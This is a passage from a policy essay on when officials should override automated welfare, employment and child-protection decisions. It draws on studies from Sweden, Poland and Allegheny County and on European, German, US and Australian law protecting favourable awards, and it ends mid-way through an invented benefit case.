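The results were more encouraging for one small group. Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation of coaching had to record a reason, and in 69 cases they recorded that the person had good chances of finding work anyway. The share of this group who found work was 6.8 percentage points above the 55.6 per cent that Rambjer would expect from random choice. She suggests that having to give a reason may have made caseworkers more careful. They had also usually reached a follow-up meeting, which is longer than a first one, and knew more about the person by then. Either could explain the result,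 but with only 69 cases it could also be due to chance.

### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

From 2014, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" based on answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after interviewing the person. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most employment programmes, and they could not appeal.

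Counsellors could change an unemployed person's profile but hardly ever did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a ministry figure showing changes in 0.58 per cent of all profilings. The rate was higher in later years but stayed below 4 per cent. Still, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had used the option at least once. This is consistent with the low overall rate because there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor in 2014, so 0.58 per cent comes to one or two changes each.

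The usual explanation for such a low rate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports an early experiment on it. Volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

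Automation bias does not explain the Polish counsellors' behaviour very well, because many of them disliked the tool. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were reluctant to override it despite being critical of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The government decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019. A counsellor who thinks the tool is useless in general can still fail to notice that it is wrong in a particular case, so automation bias may have played some part, but trust in the software was probably not the main reason for the counsellors' reluctance.

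Time pressure is a simpler explanation. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015 more than two-thirds of interviews lasted four minutes or less. In that time a counsellor will seldom learn anything about a person that is not already in the software's data.

Counsellors also had to type a justification when they changed a profile, but not when they accepted it. The ministry could inspect these justifications, and the software warned counsellors that it recorded every change. A counsellor might therefore have accepted a profile she was fairly sure was wrong, especially with the next person already waiting.

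Some counsellors could also influence the result without an override. The list of reasons a person might struggle to find work had no entry for homelessness, so counsellors picked something close, such as "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Another strategy was to ensure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The system would not record an answer chosen to influence the result as a change of profile, so the 0.58 per cent figure understates how much counsellors shaped the results and is a poor measure of how often they agreed with the system.

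The Polish figures cannot show how much each of these explanations contributed, because short interviews, typed justifications and warnings were all part of the same system. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on officers' cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances, which she divides into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An agency could separate the explanations by dropping the typed justification in some randomly chosen offices and doubling the interview time in others, then checking where overrides rise and whether the extra overrides are correct.

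Experience in other countries supports her emphasis on circumstances, because override rates vary more than they would if people had a fixed tendency to defer to computers. Swedish caseworkers also had instructions to follow the recommendation in most cases, according to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, but they departed from it more than 20 times as often as the Polish counsellors. The comparison is rough, since the Polish figure counts formal changes and the Swedish one compares the recommendation with what happened. In a randomised pilot that Behncke and colleagues evaluated in 2006, caseworkers followed a targeting tool's recommendations so little that the tool had no measurable effect on employment.

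### Wrong scores on a child protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether child protection workers notice errors. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report for investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows the screener a risk score, and for a time it miscalculated some of these scores.

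De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), compared the scores shown to call screeners with the scores the model should have given. If two calls both showed a score of 9 but the correct scores were 9 and 15, a screener who relied only on the displayed score would treat them alike. A screener who also listened to the caller and read the family's file would be more likely to send an investigator to the family whose score should have been 15, even without knowing that the displayed score was wrong.

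The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the same tool, found a similar pattern. Overall, screeners were more likely to screen in a report when the score they saw was too low.

These are the best results for override in any public service, but they have limits. The researchers used the model's correct score as their standard, and that score is only a prediction. They showed that screeners' decisions moved towards what the working software would have advised, but not that screeners can improve on working software. The later study also found that senior screeners sent more reports for investigation than junior and temporary staff did, for reports with the same characteristics and scores, so a family's chance of a visit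 depended partly on which screener took the call.

The results probably differ from Sweden's because the software's errors were of a different kind. In Allegheny County the software had malfunctioned, and a screener with access to the family's history could see that the score did not match it. In Sweden the software was working as designed, though not very well, and caseworkers had to make better forecasts than it did from a short meeting. People may be good at noticing that a result does not fit the facts but poor at deciding how much weight to give each fact.

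In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave randomly chosen child protection workers access to an algorithm's advice and compared them with workers who had no access. According to Stockholm University's *New Working Paper*, access reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, especially for disadvantaged groups, and reduced surveillance of Black children. This is good evidence for letting people decide with the help of a score, but weaker evidence about overrides, because the trial did not compare workers' decisions with the algorithm's own.

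### Who gains when officers override

Officers may also override more readily for some groups than for others. Rambjer found that the Swedish software recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers reduced the imbalance by sending more native-born people on programmes. Employment then fell among the native-born and did not change among immigrants.

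Overrides can also favour one kind of outcome, whichever group a person belongs to. *The human factor* (2019), a study of American immigration officers and a risk classification tool, found that officers disagreed with the tool more often when it rated a person low-risk than high-risk, and interpreted this as a preference for tougher outcomes. The officers' punitive bias also changed measurably in the days after their union endorsed Donald Trump, although nothing about the people they were assessing had changed. These decisions are very different from those in aged care, but benefit officers also work under governments and managers who make it known whether they want spending to fall.

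Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether prejudice affects which advice people accept. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants made hypothetical decisions after receiving a prediction from an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, the 605 participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype about the person being assessed, a pattern called selective adherence. The pattern was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

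The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority relied on a discriminatory risk algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public for other reasons. People who know they are in an experiment may also take more care than they do at the end of a long working day.

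Selective adherence matters for benefits because overrides that look fair individually can still treat groups unequally. Suppose software wrongly gives ten people in each of two groups a low level of care, and an officer corrects eight cases in one group and three in the other. All eleven corrections are right and make the results more accurate, but they leave two people in the first group and seven in the second on the wrong level, although the software had treated the groups alike.

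### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government software. He argues that these policies assume people can do this well, when most of the evidence suggests they can't.

Green thinks policies that rely on officials to check automated decisions are worse than useless because they make bad software acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting a tool decide alone can adopt it anyway by promising that an official will check the results. If the tool then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. He would require the agency to show in advance that the software suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

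In the Polish system, the law left the final classification to a counsellor, but counsellors changed the software's profile in only about one case in 170. Their power to override the software was therefore a weak defence of the system.

One reply to Green is that people can notice when software has gone wrong, as the child protection findings show. Another is that agencies can remove the causes of much of the bad oversight he describes. Polish counsellors might have done better with half an hour for each interview and no green warning. Green could fairly answer that agencies buy this software partly to save staff time, so few will pay for the half hour.

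Agencies can also adopt poor software without promising any oversight. Australia took the override away from aged care assessors and kept using the IAT, although nobody had independently evaluated its clinical accuracy. If the software is going to decide anyway, a person with an unusual condition is better off when someone can correct the result. The reviews Green proposes could stop or improve a bad tool, but they would not help Donna leave hospital this week.

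An agency can adopt Green's proposal and still give officers the power to override its software. His argument is strongest against treating that power as evidence that the software is safe. An agency should have to justify its software as though no officer would correct it, and show separately that its officers' corrections help.

### Information, feedback and time

Overrides have worked best where the officer had relevant information that the software lacked. This was true of the hotline screeners, who could hear the caller, and apparently of the best bail judges. The claimant may have more information than either the officer or the software. In German data, unemployed people's expectations about finding work sometimes contained information missing from a machine learning model's predictions, and caseworkers' forecasts did so to a lesser extent. Officers may learn more by asking the claimant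 why a result seems wrong than by rereading the file.

Officers also need to know what the software has already taken into account, or they may count the same fact twice. A Swedish caseworker sees the recommendation and a ranked list of factors, but not the score, so she cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* quotes an official who could not work out what "tips the scale" when the answer was no. A caseworker may send someone on a programme because they have been out of work for a year, without knowing how much weight the software already gave that fact.

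The case for feedback is mostly common sense, since none of these studies varied it. Forecasters improve when they find out how their forecasts turned out. Swedish caseworkers were unlikely to find out, because a local office took over anyone who joined a programme, and those who looked for work alone met a randomly assigned caseworker at their next review. A caseworker could make the same mistake for years without hearing about it. This may partly explain why so few did better than the software, but testing that would take a trial.

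Evidence about the effect of time is also indirect. Polish counsellors had about five minutes and almost never changed a profile. The 69 Swedish departures that turned out well mostly came from longer meetings. Neither finding isolates the effect of time, because the Polish counsellors also faced a warning and a form, and the Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason.

### From predictions to rules-based benefits

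The Swedish, bail and child protection tools predict an event, such as whether a person will find a job, so researchers can later check whether it happened. Rules-based benefit decisions have no such event to check. Whether someone's rent counts towards a housing payment, for example, depends on what the law says. The findings therefore transfer better to benefits that rely on predictions than to those that rely on rules.

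The studies have almost no bearing on a simple payment formula, because it leaves an officer nothing to forecast. The hotline study gives some reason to think, though, that officers would notice a plainly wrong input figure.

A needs classification like the IAT is closer to the tools in the studies, because its weights are partly expert estimates and partly predictions. The Swedish results suggest that assessors who disagree with those weights may well do worse than the software, even if the weights are mediocre. But an aged care assessor can spend two hours in someone's home, and learns far more about the person than a Swedish caseworker does in a remote meeting. The assessor also enters the answers that the software uses, so the score already reflects much of this knowledge, except for anything the questions didn't cover.

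This suggests that an officer should be able to replace a level only by naming a fact about the person that the software did not use or got wrong, such as Donna's habit of getting lost near her own home, if the assessment had no place to record it. Disagreeing with the weight the software gave a fact should not be enough. An officer who believes that the software gives dementia too little weight may be right, but that is a reason to repair the rule. Until it is repaired, officers should override on that ground only for people who cannot safely wait.

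Such a limit might tempt an officer to search the file for an unused fact to justify a conclusion she had already reached. A reviewer could catch some of this by asking whether the fact she named affects how much care the person needs.

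## Replacing a favourable decision with an unfavourable one

A fact the software missed can be a reason to lower someone's level of care as well as to raise it. Lowering it is riskier because the person already receives the care and may have arranged their life around it.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Moskal v. Poland* (2009), Maria Moskal, a clerk at a Polish telecommunications company, applied in August 2001 for an early-retirement pension to look after her seven-year-old son, who had asthma. She sent a specialist's certificate that he needed her constant care, and the social security board awarded the pension on 29 August. Relying on the pension, she resigned two days later from the job she had held for thirty years. The following June the board decided that her son had never been ill enough for her to qualify, and it stopped the pension within a week.

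Officials made both of those decisions. Software now makes many awards of this kind, and an officer with unrestricted power to override them could take one away just as quickly.

### Why an award deserves protection

People rely on awards. Moskal had to give up her job to receive the pension, so she was left with neither when the board revoked it. But nobody has relied on a wrong award if an officer spots it before the agency tells the person about it. Someone who expected $400 a fortnight and receives $4,000 should suspect a mistake. Reliance is also a better reason for giving people warning and time to adjust than for paying them indefinitely.

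Wrongly losing a benefit can leave people without food or care. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man, "Mr D", who lived in Australia on a temporary visa while seeking protection. He won his case at a tribunal, but the immigration department's records left out the reason for a later, related ruling, and the department's computer automatically cancelled his visa. He was then suspended from his job, and his family had no income for over two months. The department refused two applications for a new visa and told him to stop making fresh complaints. Mr D lost a visa, but a family living on a benefit would be in much the same position if the benefit stopped.

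Someone the agency wrongly refuses at the start can also go hungry, so this argument supports correcting refusals too. People who lose an award are worse off in one respect, because they have often given up whatever they lived on before.

Another reason to protect a favourable decision is that the agency is responsible for the error. An agency that can always pass the cost of its mistakes to claimants has less reason to avoid them. This is a strong argument against recovering money the claimant has already spent. It is a weaker argument for continuing the payments, because an agency's mistake about a man's income last year does not make him needier than a neighbour who earns the same.

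Finally, an officer under pressure to cut spending could do so through overrides, one file at a time, with no announced change of policy. Lowering one in twenty of Australia's 390,000 ongoing home care packages by one level would save at least $103 million a year. None of the studies in the previous section shows benefit officers doing this, although American immigration officers did become harsher after their union endorsed a presidential candidate. Officers may also be too generous, to please a claimant or avoid an argument. But an agency has time to trace generous mistakes, while people who lose care are often too ill to contest the decision.

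### Why an agency should still correct its mistakes

An agency must apply the law, and normally may not pay people whom the law excludes. Parliament can protect some mistaken awards, and an officer who leaves a protected award in place is applying the law. Without such a provision, sympathy for the recipient does not justify leaving a mistaken award in place.

The objection that this is unfair to other claimants is harder to answer. Suppose two mothers have sons with equally mild asthma, and the board wrongly gives one a pension and rightly refuses the other. Leaving the award in place treats them differently for no good reason. One reply is that taking away the first woman's pension does nothing for the second. That works for a pension with an open-ended budget, but less well for home care, where there is a queue and giving one person too large a package may delay someone else's.

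A home care package that is one level too high also costs the public at least $5,300 a year, or $53,000 over ten years. Most of that is future spending, which the agency can avoid by correcting the level from now on.

Defenders of awards overlook debt more often than any other objection. If an agency overpays a woman by $100 a fortnight and can recover the money, she owes $5,200 after two years. A rule that stops officers from correcting her award would then hurt her, because her debt would grow for as long as the error stood. A rule that protects wrong awards therefore needs to deal with past payments too. Australian social security law does this in part. The Secretary must generally waive any part of a debt that arose solely from the government's error if the person received the money in good faith, unless the agency catches the error early.

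### Stopping a payment and reclaiming it

Most of these objections are much weaker if the agency corrects an award for the future and leaves past payments alone. The European Court of Human Rights has developed this distinction in cases about the right to property, which covers a welfare benefit once an authority has awarded it.

In Moskal's case the court accepted that authorities should be able to correct their mistakes, even careless ones. Otherwise some people would be unjustly enriched, people rightly refused a benefit would be treated unfairly, and scarce public money would go to the wrong people. But a correction must not place an excessive burden on the individual, and the court said it would judge that burden differently when the authorities alone had caused the mistake. Moskal had lost her only income almost overnight. She qualified for another benefit, worth about half as much,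 but the authorities took three years to grant it. Although the board had never asked her to repay the money, the court found a violation by four votes to three and awarded her 15,000 euros.

The three dissenting judges said reclaiming the past payments would have been disproportionate, but stopping future ones was not. They thought the majority's reasoning would require Poland to pay a pension to someone who had never qualified for it, possibly until she reached retirement age in 2015.

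The dissenters have the better argument about how long a mistake should last, and the majority about how the board ended it. Requiring the agency to give notice and to move the person onto any other benefit they qualify for before the old one stops would be consistent with both arguments. If the board had done this, Moskal would still have lost half her pension, but she wouldn't have gone without any benefit while the authorities considered the replacement.

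Ilinka Čakarević's case concerned payments already made. She lost her job in Croatia when her employer became insolvent, and was too ill to work. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), the employment office extended her unemployment benefit "until further notice" without mentioning that the law allowed only twelve more months. It kept paying her for almost three years after that period ended. Then it stopped the benefit and demanded that she repay about 2,600 euros, to which the courts later added interest.

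The office offered to let her repay the money in sixty monthly instalments of about 43 euros, before interest. The benefit had been only about 59 euros a month when it was renewed, and she no longer received it. The court held that the demand was an excessive burden because she had acted in good faith and had spent the money on basic living costs.

The judgment also sets out a general rule that a decision may be changed for the future, but a person who did not contribute to the mistake can usually expect to keep what they have already received, unless there are weighty reasons against this.

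### The cost threshold

An agency that may correct awards for the future still has to decide how sure an officer must be before doing so. One approach is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let *D* be the harm from refusing an eligible person, *P* the harm from paying an ineligible one, and *q* the probability that the person concerned is ineligible.

If the officer leaves the award in place, the expected cost is *qP*. If she replaces it with a refusal, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*D*. She should replace it only if

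*qP* > (1 − *q*)*D*

which is the same as

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *P*)

Suppose that wrongly refusing someone does $4,000 worth of harm and wrongly paying them does $1,000 worth. An officer should then remove an award only if she is more than 80 per cent sure (4,000 / 5,000) that the person is ineligible. If she is 60 per cent sure, the expected harm is $600 from keeping the award and $1,600 from removing it, so she should keep it. At 90 per cent, the figures are $900 and $400, so she should remove it.

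By the same reasoning, the officer should replace the software's refusal with a grant if the probability that the person is eligible exceeds *P* / (*D* + *P*), which is 20 per cent here.

The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of *D* to *P*, which is a matter of judgement. If a family lives on the payment, *D* might be ten times *P*, and the threshold would be 91 per cent. If the payment is a small supplement for someone with savings, *D* and *P* might be equal, and the threshold would be 50 per cent. In a programme with a fixed budget and a queue, *P* includes the harm to whoever is waiting for the money. If that person needs it as badly as the current recipient, *P* is about as large as *D*, and the threshold again falls towards 50 per cent. In Australian home care, this applies only if the money would reach somebody in the queue, which was doubtful in a year when the government reportedly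 underspent.

So far the formula draws one line, at a 20 per cent chance of eligibility, whether the person starts with a grant or a refusal. It gives no extra weight to the fact that someone already has the award. To include that, let *R* be the disruption of losing an award, which people suffer whether or not they were entitled to it. The officer should then remove the award only if

*q* > (*D* + *R*) / (*D* + *P*)

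If *R* is $500 in the example, the threshold rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If *R* is larger than *P*, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, and the officer should leave the award in place even when she is certain it is wrong. Moskal's case was arguably like this at first, since she had given up her job for the pension and then lost the pension within a week of the board's decision. But an agency can reduce *R* by giving notice and arranging a replacement benefit, which may make correction worthwhile.

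### Less harm, more errors

The cost threshold conflicts with the rule that substituted decisions must be at least as accurate as the automated ones. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of the decisions they replace were wrong. An officer who follows the cost threshold will turn refusals into grants even when the chance of eligibility is between 20 and 50 per cent, and most of those grants will be mistakes.

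Suppose the software refuses 100 people who each have a 30 per cent chance of being eligible.

| | Leave the refusals | Grant all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 30 | 0 |
| People wrongly paid | 0 | 70 |
| Total errors | 30 | 70 |
| Harm at $4,000 and $1,000 | $120,000 | $70,000 |

Granting the benefit in all 100 cases reduces the harm by $50,000 but adds 40 errors. If these cases were part of 10,000 decisions, accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points.

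Unlike a low threshold for new grants, strong protection for favourable decisions is compatible with the accuracy rule. If 100 people have awards and each has a 70 per cent chance of being ineligible, removing every award would correct 70 errors and introduce 30. An officer who follows the cost threshold leaves the awards in place. The agency misses a chance to improve its accuracy, but its decisions become no less accurate, because the officer has not replaced any of them.

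It is better to keep the plain count of errors as a limit and inquire further into the cases between 20 and 50 per cent. Counting each wrongful refusal as four errors would resolve the conflict, but the agency could then report success while most of its new grants went to ineligible people, which is hard to defend to anyone in the queue. In the example, leaving a refusal in place does $1,200 of harm on average, so a phone call to a doctor, or even a home visit, is worth making if it costs less than that and would settle the question. Where the law allows provisional payments, the officer can also pay the person while checking.

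### Why officers cannot decide by formula

An officer generally has to decide whether a person meets the legal conditions, and a 30 per cent chance that they do is not enough. If she grants a benefit to someone she believes is probably ineligible, she has not applied the law, even if her calculations are correct. Parliament could lower the standard for a particular benefit, or give claimants the benefit of the doubt, but an officer can't do either on her own.

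The formula would also treat people with the same disability differently. *D* is higher for a woman with no savings than for one with a rich son, so the woman without savings would need less proof. Means tests already account for wealth, so it would be odd to count it again when deciding whether someone can walk.

Officers' probability estimates would be unreliable anyway. Few officers can tell a 75 per cent chance of ineligibility from an 85 per cent one, and an officer who had already decided to cut an award could simply write down the higher figure.

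Legislators can still use the formula when they choose a standard of proof expressed in words. The American standard of "clear and convincing evidence" lies between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". A legislature that thinks wrongful losses are several times worse than wrongful payments has good reason to adopt something like it. Agencies can use the formula to decide whose files to check first. An officer may investigate an award because she thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, provided that the award continues in the meantime.

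### Binding findings and protected reliance

American veterans' law protects individual findings rather than whole awards. Under a 2017 provision, *§ 5104A. Binding nature of favorable findings* (govinfo), any finding in a claimant's favour binds later decision-makers in the Department of Veterans Affairs unless clear and convincing evidence rebuts it.

Suppose the department accepts that a veteran has a damaged knee but refuses compensation because no evidence links the injury to his service. If he later finds an army medical record of the injury, he can rely on the department's earlier finding and doesn't have to prove again that the knee is damaged, even though he lost his original claim.

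In the regulation that applies this rule, which FindLaw reproduces as *§ 38.3.104 Binding nature of decisions*, the exception instead requires evidence that identifies a "clear and unmistakable error" in the finding. In veterans' law that phrase usually means an error that reasonable people could not dispute, so the regulation seems to protect claimants more than the statute does. For example, an officer might have convincing evidence that a knee is healthy but be unable to show that the earlier doctor made an indisputable mistake. A drafter who borrows this model should use one of the two phrases throughout.

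Binding findings would suit a needs assessment well. Someone who asks for more help at night would know that the officer could not casually reopen the finding that she needs help to shower. That would remove one reason people are afraid to ask for a review.

In Germany, section 45 of Book X of the Social Code limits when officials can withdraw a favourable decision that was unlawful from the start. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, explains how to apply it in its staff instructions, *§ 45 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen begünstigenden Verwaltungsaktes* (2018). The agency must prove that the conditions for withdrawal are met. It may not withdraw a decision if the person relied on it and their reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. Reliance normally deserves protection if the person has spent the money or made a financial commitment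 that they cannot undo without unreasonable hardship, but having spent past payments does not protect future ones.

People cannot claim this protection if they obtained the decision by fraud, threats or bribery, if they gave materially false or incomplete information deliberately or through gross negligence, or if they knew the decision was unlawful or were grossly negligent in not knowing. Under the instructions, someone who gave correct information may assume the agency used it correctly.

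Time limits also apply. An agency can normally withdraw a continuing award only within two years of notifying the person, or ten years in most cases of bad faith. There is no fixed limit for fraud. As a rule, the agency can withdraw an award for the past only if the person acted in bad faith, and must do so within a year of learning the relevant facts. The instructions give the example of M, who obtained a year's unemployment benefit by fraud. The agency learned of this on 20 June 2017, but nobody acted until an official came across the file in May 2018. He wrote to M and gave him until 25 June 2018 to reply. The one-year limit expired before that date, so M kept the money although he had admitted the fraud.

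Although that result looks absurd, the deadline gives the agency a strong reason to act promptly, which the Polish and Croatian authorities lacked. The two-year limit has a more serious drawback, because Čakarević's office took nearly four years to notice its mistake and under German law might have had to keep paying an award she should never have had.

HVBG's *Zur Rücknahme eines Verwaltungsaktes nach § 45 Abs. 1 SGB X* (1997), a bulletin from Germany's federation of accident insurers, reports a social court's ruling that an agency may withdraw a favourable decision only if it is proven to be unlawful. Unfavourable decisions fall under section 44, the subject of Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018). If an agency wrongly withheld a benefit because it misapplied the law or got the facts wrong, it must generally withdraw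 the refusal and pay arrears, even after the time for an appeal has passed.

A claimant's protection under these rules should be the same whether a person or a computer made the award. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X Inhaltsübersicht*, a table of contents for Book X, lists section 31a, on fully automated decisions, in the same chapter as sections 44 and 45. Section 31a treats an automated decision as an administrative act, and sections 44 and 45 apply to administrative acts.

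Section 45 would probably have protected Moskal. The board acted within two years, but she had supplied a genuine certificate and had resigned from her job, a commitment she could not easily undo. The American rule might have helped her less, because an independent expert examined her son and concluded that he did not need permanent care, and a decision-maker could well have found that evidence clear and convincing.

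### Changes in one direction only

Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister replace a computer's decision, but only with one that is more favourable to the applicant. Section 495A, which dates from 2001, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the minister's own, as LSJ explains. The Department of Home Affairs uses computers in decisions to grant visas, including student visas, according to The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*.

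The power appears to have other conditions, including evidence that the program was not working correctly when it made the decision. If so, it would not help people in Donna's position, because her low level of care may have come from software that worked as its designers intended. The power also seems to leave the minister free to ignore a request. A drafter could copy the section's direction without its other limits, but should first check those limits against the current Act.

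The section also does not protect a visa from cancellation. The Act has separate powers to cancel visas, for example when the holder gave incorrect information, and each has its own grounds and procedure. This separation is the most useful part of the model because an officer can correct the computer only in the applicant's favour, while an official who wants to cancel a visa must use a different power and justify it.

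Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* states that the agency uses fully automated decisions only when the outcome favours the claimant. If someone applies for Scottish Child Payment and meets the criteria, the computer makes the award. If they do not, a case worker assesses the application by hand. A case worker also assesses the case when Britain's benefits department transfers a disability award to Scotland and the two agencies' records do not match.

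This puts officers' time where a mistake would do most harm, and no one receives a refusal from a machine. The one gap concerns two of the Best Start Grant payments, which help with the costs of young children. For these, the computer checks for an existing award of Scottish Child Payment. If there is none, it takes no further action and the parent has to apply. A parent who doesn't know about the grant therefore misses the payment without receiving a refusal they could challenge.

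The Scottish approach does not settle what to do when software makes an award by mistake. It would also be difficult to apply to graded benefits. Scottish Child Payment is a yes-or-no award, but Australian home care comes in levels, and Donna's level 1 is technically a grant. Under a rule that software may only make favourable decisions, the IAT could have put her on level 1 without anyone looking at her case. For graded benefits, cases would need to go to an officer whenever the software proposes less than the person asked for or already has.

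| Model | What it protects | When an official can still reduce or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 495B, Australia | Automated visa decisions | Never under this section, though other powers allow cancellation |
| Section 5104A, United States | Each finding in a veteran's favour | On clear and convincing evidence |
| Section 45, Germany | Awards on which people have reasonably relied | In bad faith cases, or if the public interest outweighs reliance, within time limits |
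| European Court of Human Rights | Awards, as a form of property | If the law allows it and the burden is not excessive |
| Social Security Scotland | Claimants, against automated refusals | When a case worker decides |

### What counts as clear grounds

Together, these laws support a short list of reasons for replacing a favourable decision with an unfavourable one. The agency should have to prove the reason it relies on by clear and convincing evidence.

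1. **Fraud or misstatement.** The person knowingly or very carelessly gave false or incomplete information, and the award depended on it. If the agency would have made the same award on the true facts, this ground does not apply. It is the only one of the four that should normally allow the agency to recover past payments.
2. **A proven change of circumstances.** The award was right when the agency made it, but something relevant has changed since. The officer should be able to say what changed and when, and show that it will last. A man who needed help after a hip operation and now climbs the stairs alone every day has changed. A man who managed it once, on the day of the visit, may not have.
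3. **A demonstrable error of fact.** A reliable record shows that a fact behind the award was wrong, such as an income figure that belonged to someone else with the same name. Anyone who looked at the record should be able to see the mistake.
4. **A demonstrable error of law.** On the true facts, no reasonable reading of the law would have allowed the award. If the law left room for judgement and the award fell within it, there was no error.

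If the agency made the error and the person acted in good faith, the new decision should apply only to the future, and only after a period of notice. If the person's circumstances changed and they knew they had to report the change but did not, the new decision can take effect from the date of the change.

A difference of opinion alone is not a ground for replacing a favourable decision with an unfavourable one. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in June 2003 that an authority could not reopen a pension case just because it had reassessed the evidence submitted with the application. This is particularly important for levels of care, where two qualified reviewers can easily differ by one level. If an officer would have chosen level 4 for a woman on level 5, that does not show that level 5 was wrong.

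The Polish rule did not protect Moskal, because the courts found that the board had discovered new circumstances when its doctor reviewed her son's full medical record. Yet that record already existed when the board made the award, and the Supreme Court noted that her certificate did not say what the boy was unable to do. An agency that makes awards on little evidence can nearly always find something "new" by examining the case more closely later. A drafter can prevent this by making the test whether the fact shows that the award was plainly wrong, rather than whether the agency has only just read it.

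Several other reasons should also fail:

- a fraud-risk score or an anonymous tip, either of which may justify an inquiry but proves nothing
- a document that the agency has lost
- a lower result from a new version of the software, when neither the person nor the law has changed
- the cost of the package, or pressure on the programme's budget

### A ban or a higher threshold

A total ban on downward overrides is easy to understand and hard to abuse. People can ask for a second look without fear of a worse decision, and managers cannot use overrides to save money. But a ban also leaves every overgenerous award in place, including those obtained by lying.

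A higher threshold lets officers correct clear errors, as long as they keep to it. Suppose the software makes 1,000 awards, of which 100 should have been refusals, and compare a ban on removing awards with two possible tests for removing them. As before, wrongly removing an award does four times as much harm as wrongly leaving one in place.

| | Total ban | More likely than not | Clear grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
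| Awards removed | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| Rightly removed | 0 | 70 | 38 |
| Wrongly removed | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Total errors left | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Harm | $100,000 | $230,000 | $70,000 |

In this invented case, requiring clear grounds for removing an award produces more accurate decisions and less harm than banning removals. The ordinary test also improves accuracy, but it does more than twice as much harm as a ban because officers are right in only 58 per cent of their removals. Allowing removals does less harm than banning them only if the share that are right exceeds the cost threshold of 80 per cent, before counting the disruption to people who lose awards. Blind reviewers can check this share, and an agency that falls below the threshold should stop removing awards until it knows why.

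The best arrangement for Australian home care combines two powers. Assessors and delegates should be able to override a decision only to improve a person's position, as in the model clause. A small central team should have a separate power to reduce awards on clear grounds, after hearing from the person. The officer who visits an older woman at home could not then cut her care, and the central team would see enough cases to apply one standard. The 2026 override bill appears to allow changes in both directions and does not separate the two powers.

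Parliament would also have to deal with existing powers of substitution. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider how a power of substitution interacts with other review provisions in the same law. The System Governor can already replace an "incorrect" automated decision with a less favourable one, and the Secretary can do the same in social security. If those powers keep their present wording, an official barred from lowering an award under the new clause could ask a colleague to lower it under one of the existing powers.

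Officers could also avoid the restriction on lowering awards by changing the input data. An officer who is not allowed to lower a woman's care level could change "needs help with washing" to "manages alone" and run the software again. The record would then show that the software had reduced her care. The requirement for clear grounds should therefore apply to any change that leaves a person worse off, including a change to the data.

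## Handling one case from doubt to appeal

An officer has to apply all these rules in a workable order, as an invented case illustrates. A benefit pays $400 a fortnight, less half of any income above $200. Rosa cleans offices part-time and earns $300 a fortnight, so she should receive $350. But her employer's payroll system sent one payslip twice, so the software recorded her income as $600 and her payment fell to $200. The software keeps using the $600 figure until someone reports a change, and it has now underpaid her for three fortnights.

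### Finding what went wrong

Rosa rings to ask why her payment has dropped, and her call should be enough to open the case. She doesn't know about the second payslip, so the agency can't expect her to identify the error or ask for a "review" by name. The officer should record the date of the call because under some laws, including Australia's social security law, the date of a request can affect how far back arrears are paid.

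An officer may also have doubts before anyone complains, for example on seeing that a claimant's income has exactly doubled overnight. A slight doubt can be enough reason to look into a case, because doing so does not change the decision.

To find the fault, the officer needs to see what data went into the software, which rule it applied and what it worked out along the way. A screen that showed only an income of $600 and a payment of $200 would look fine, because $200 is the right payment for someone who earns $600. She needs to be able to open the income figure and see the two payslips behind it, with the source and date of each.

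| Step | With the recorded income | With Rosa's true income |
|---|---|---|
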